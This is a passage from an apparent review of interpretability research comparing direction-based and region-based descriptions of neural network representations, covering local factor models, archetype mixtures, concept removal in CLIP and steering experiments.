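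Barton and colleagues measured how well an axis ranks images with its sub-concept above other images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were 0.83 to 0.90 within the broad concept's subspace and 0.62 to 0.79 across the whole space. The comparison within the subspace is easier in one respect, because it leaves out images of unrelated concepts.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted a mixture of local factor models to two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Each vector x in region k has the form

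$$x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \epsilon$$

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are local directions, zₖ says how far x lies along each, and ε is noise. They used 1,000 to 32,000 regions with ten local directions each. In a region for film genres, one local direction separated fantasy from the rest and another separated television series.

Broad concepts often extended over several regions. For example, "emotions" covered neighbouring regions for narrower topics such as happiness and surprise. According to a language model, 61 per cent of the regions tested shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest regions, but only 20 per cent shared a theme with all three.

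Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of each decomposition was interpretable, weighting each part by its length. The share was 0.96 for the local factor models and 0.29 for sparse autoencoders. The comparison is uneven because students judged whether a local offset placed a vector among similar examples, while a language model judged whether ready-made descriptions of the autoencoder's directions fit the text.

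Their intervention tests are more informative. They changed the part of a vector thought to carry one piece of information and checked whether the model's answer changed as expected. These are the accuracies for Gemma, with and without the local directions:

| Information changed | Centres and local directions | Centres only |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85.7% | 86% |
| Language | 64.0% | 64% |
| Country | 60.0% | 59% |
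| Position of the correct answer | 80.2% | 39% |

A vector's region was enough to identify a continent, but identifying the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question depended on where the vector lay within that region.

### Mixtures of archetypes

Fel and colleagues propose that a vector is a sum of several mixtures. Each mixture is a weighted average of reference points called archetypes, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. One mixture might place an image patch among animals, close to a typical rabbit, while others place it among colours and textures. In this account, a concept is a convex region around one or more archetypes, as in Gärdenfors's theory.

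This proposal offers an answer to the counting argument. Ten yes-or-no attributes require ten mixtures of two archetypes each, and these 20 archetypes can produce all 1,024 combinations, as well as intermediate cases. The proposal also suits transformers, because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the model adds the heads' outputs together.

The evidence comes from DINOv2, which is not purely contrastive, and Fel and colleagues call it preliminary. Using about ten archetypes per image, they reconstructed DINOv2's patch vectors as accurately as a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions did. But their method chose new archetypes for each image, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. They also found that straight lines between patch vectors soon left the data, whereas paths through neighbouring vectors stayed close to it. The second result was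 almost guaranteed, because those paths run through actual data points.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the final vectors are not enough to recover the mixtures. Fel and colleagues prove that the same set of vectors can generally be split into mixtures in more than one way, and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to choose among these splits. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) adopts the idea of mixtures but still reads each type of attribute, such as colour or material, with a single linear projection.

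### Which description suits which task

Directions work better than regions for changing one attribute and leaving the others alone, because a direction can be removed from every image's vector and regions offer no comparable way to subtract an attribute. Zhao and colleagues split CLIP's vectors into 50 directions and removed the background directions from images in Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. Accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background rose from 38.1 to 60.7 per cent. When Bhalla and colleagues removed words for glasses from SpLiCE's descriptions of faces, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88 to 69 per cent, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97 to 96.

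Directions are also useful for finding an attribute across many kinds of object. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), the nine images with the highest scores for "a red background" all had prominent red tones. But top-scoring images can be misleading, since Szegedy and colleagues found coherent sets of images even along random directions. A fair test would also include images with middling scores.

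Regions work better than directions for sorting a collection into groups, as Clio does with conversations, and for finding near-duplicates. They also help detect unfamiliar inputs, because a vector can score highly along the "dog" direction and still lie far from every image the researcher has collected. A density estimate would reveal that distance.

A region can also be a better target for steering, which means changing a model's internal vectors to influence its output. Steering towards a region can stop at its centre, whereas a direction has no endpoint, and adding too much of it gives a vector unlike any the model normally produces. Shafran and colleagues scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. The median score for steering towards centres was roughly double that for sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, apart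 from one layer. Mentioning the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.
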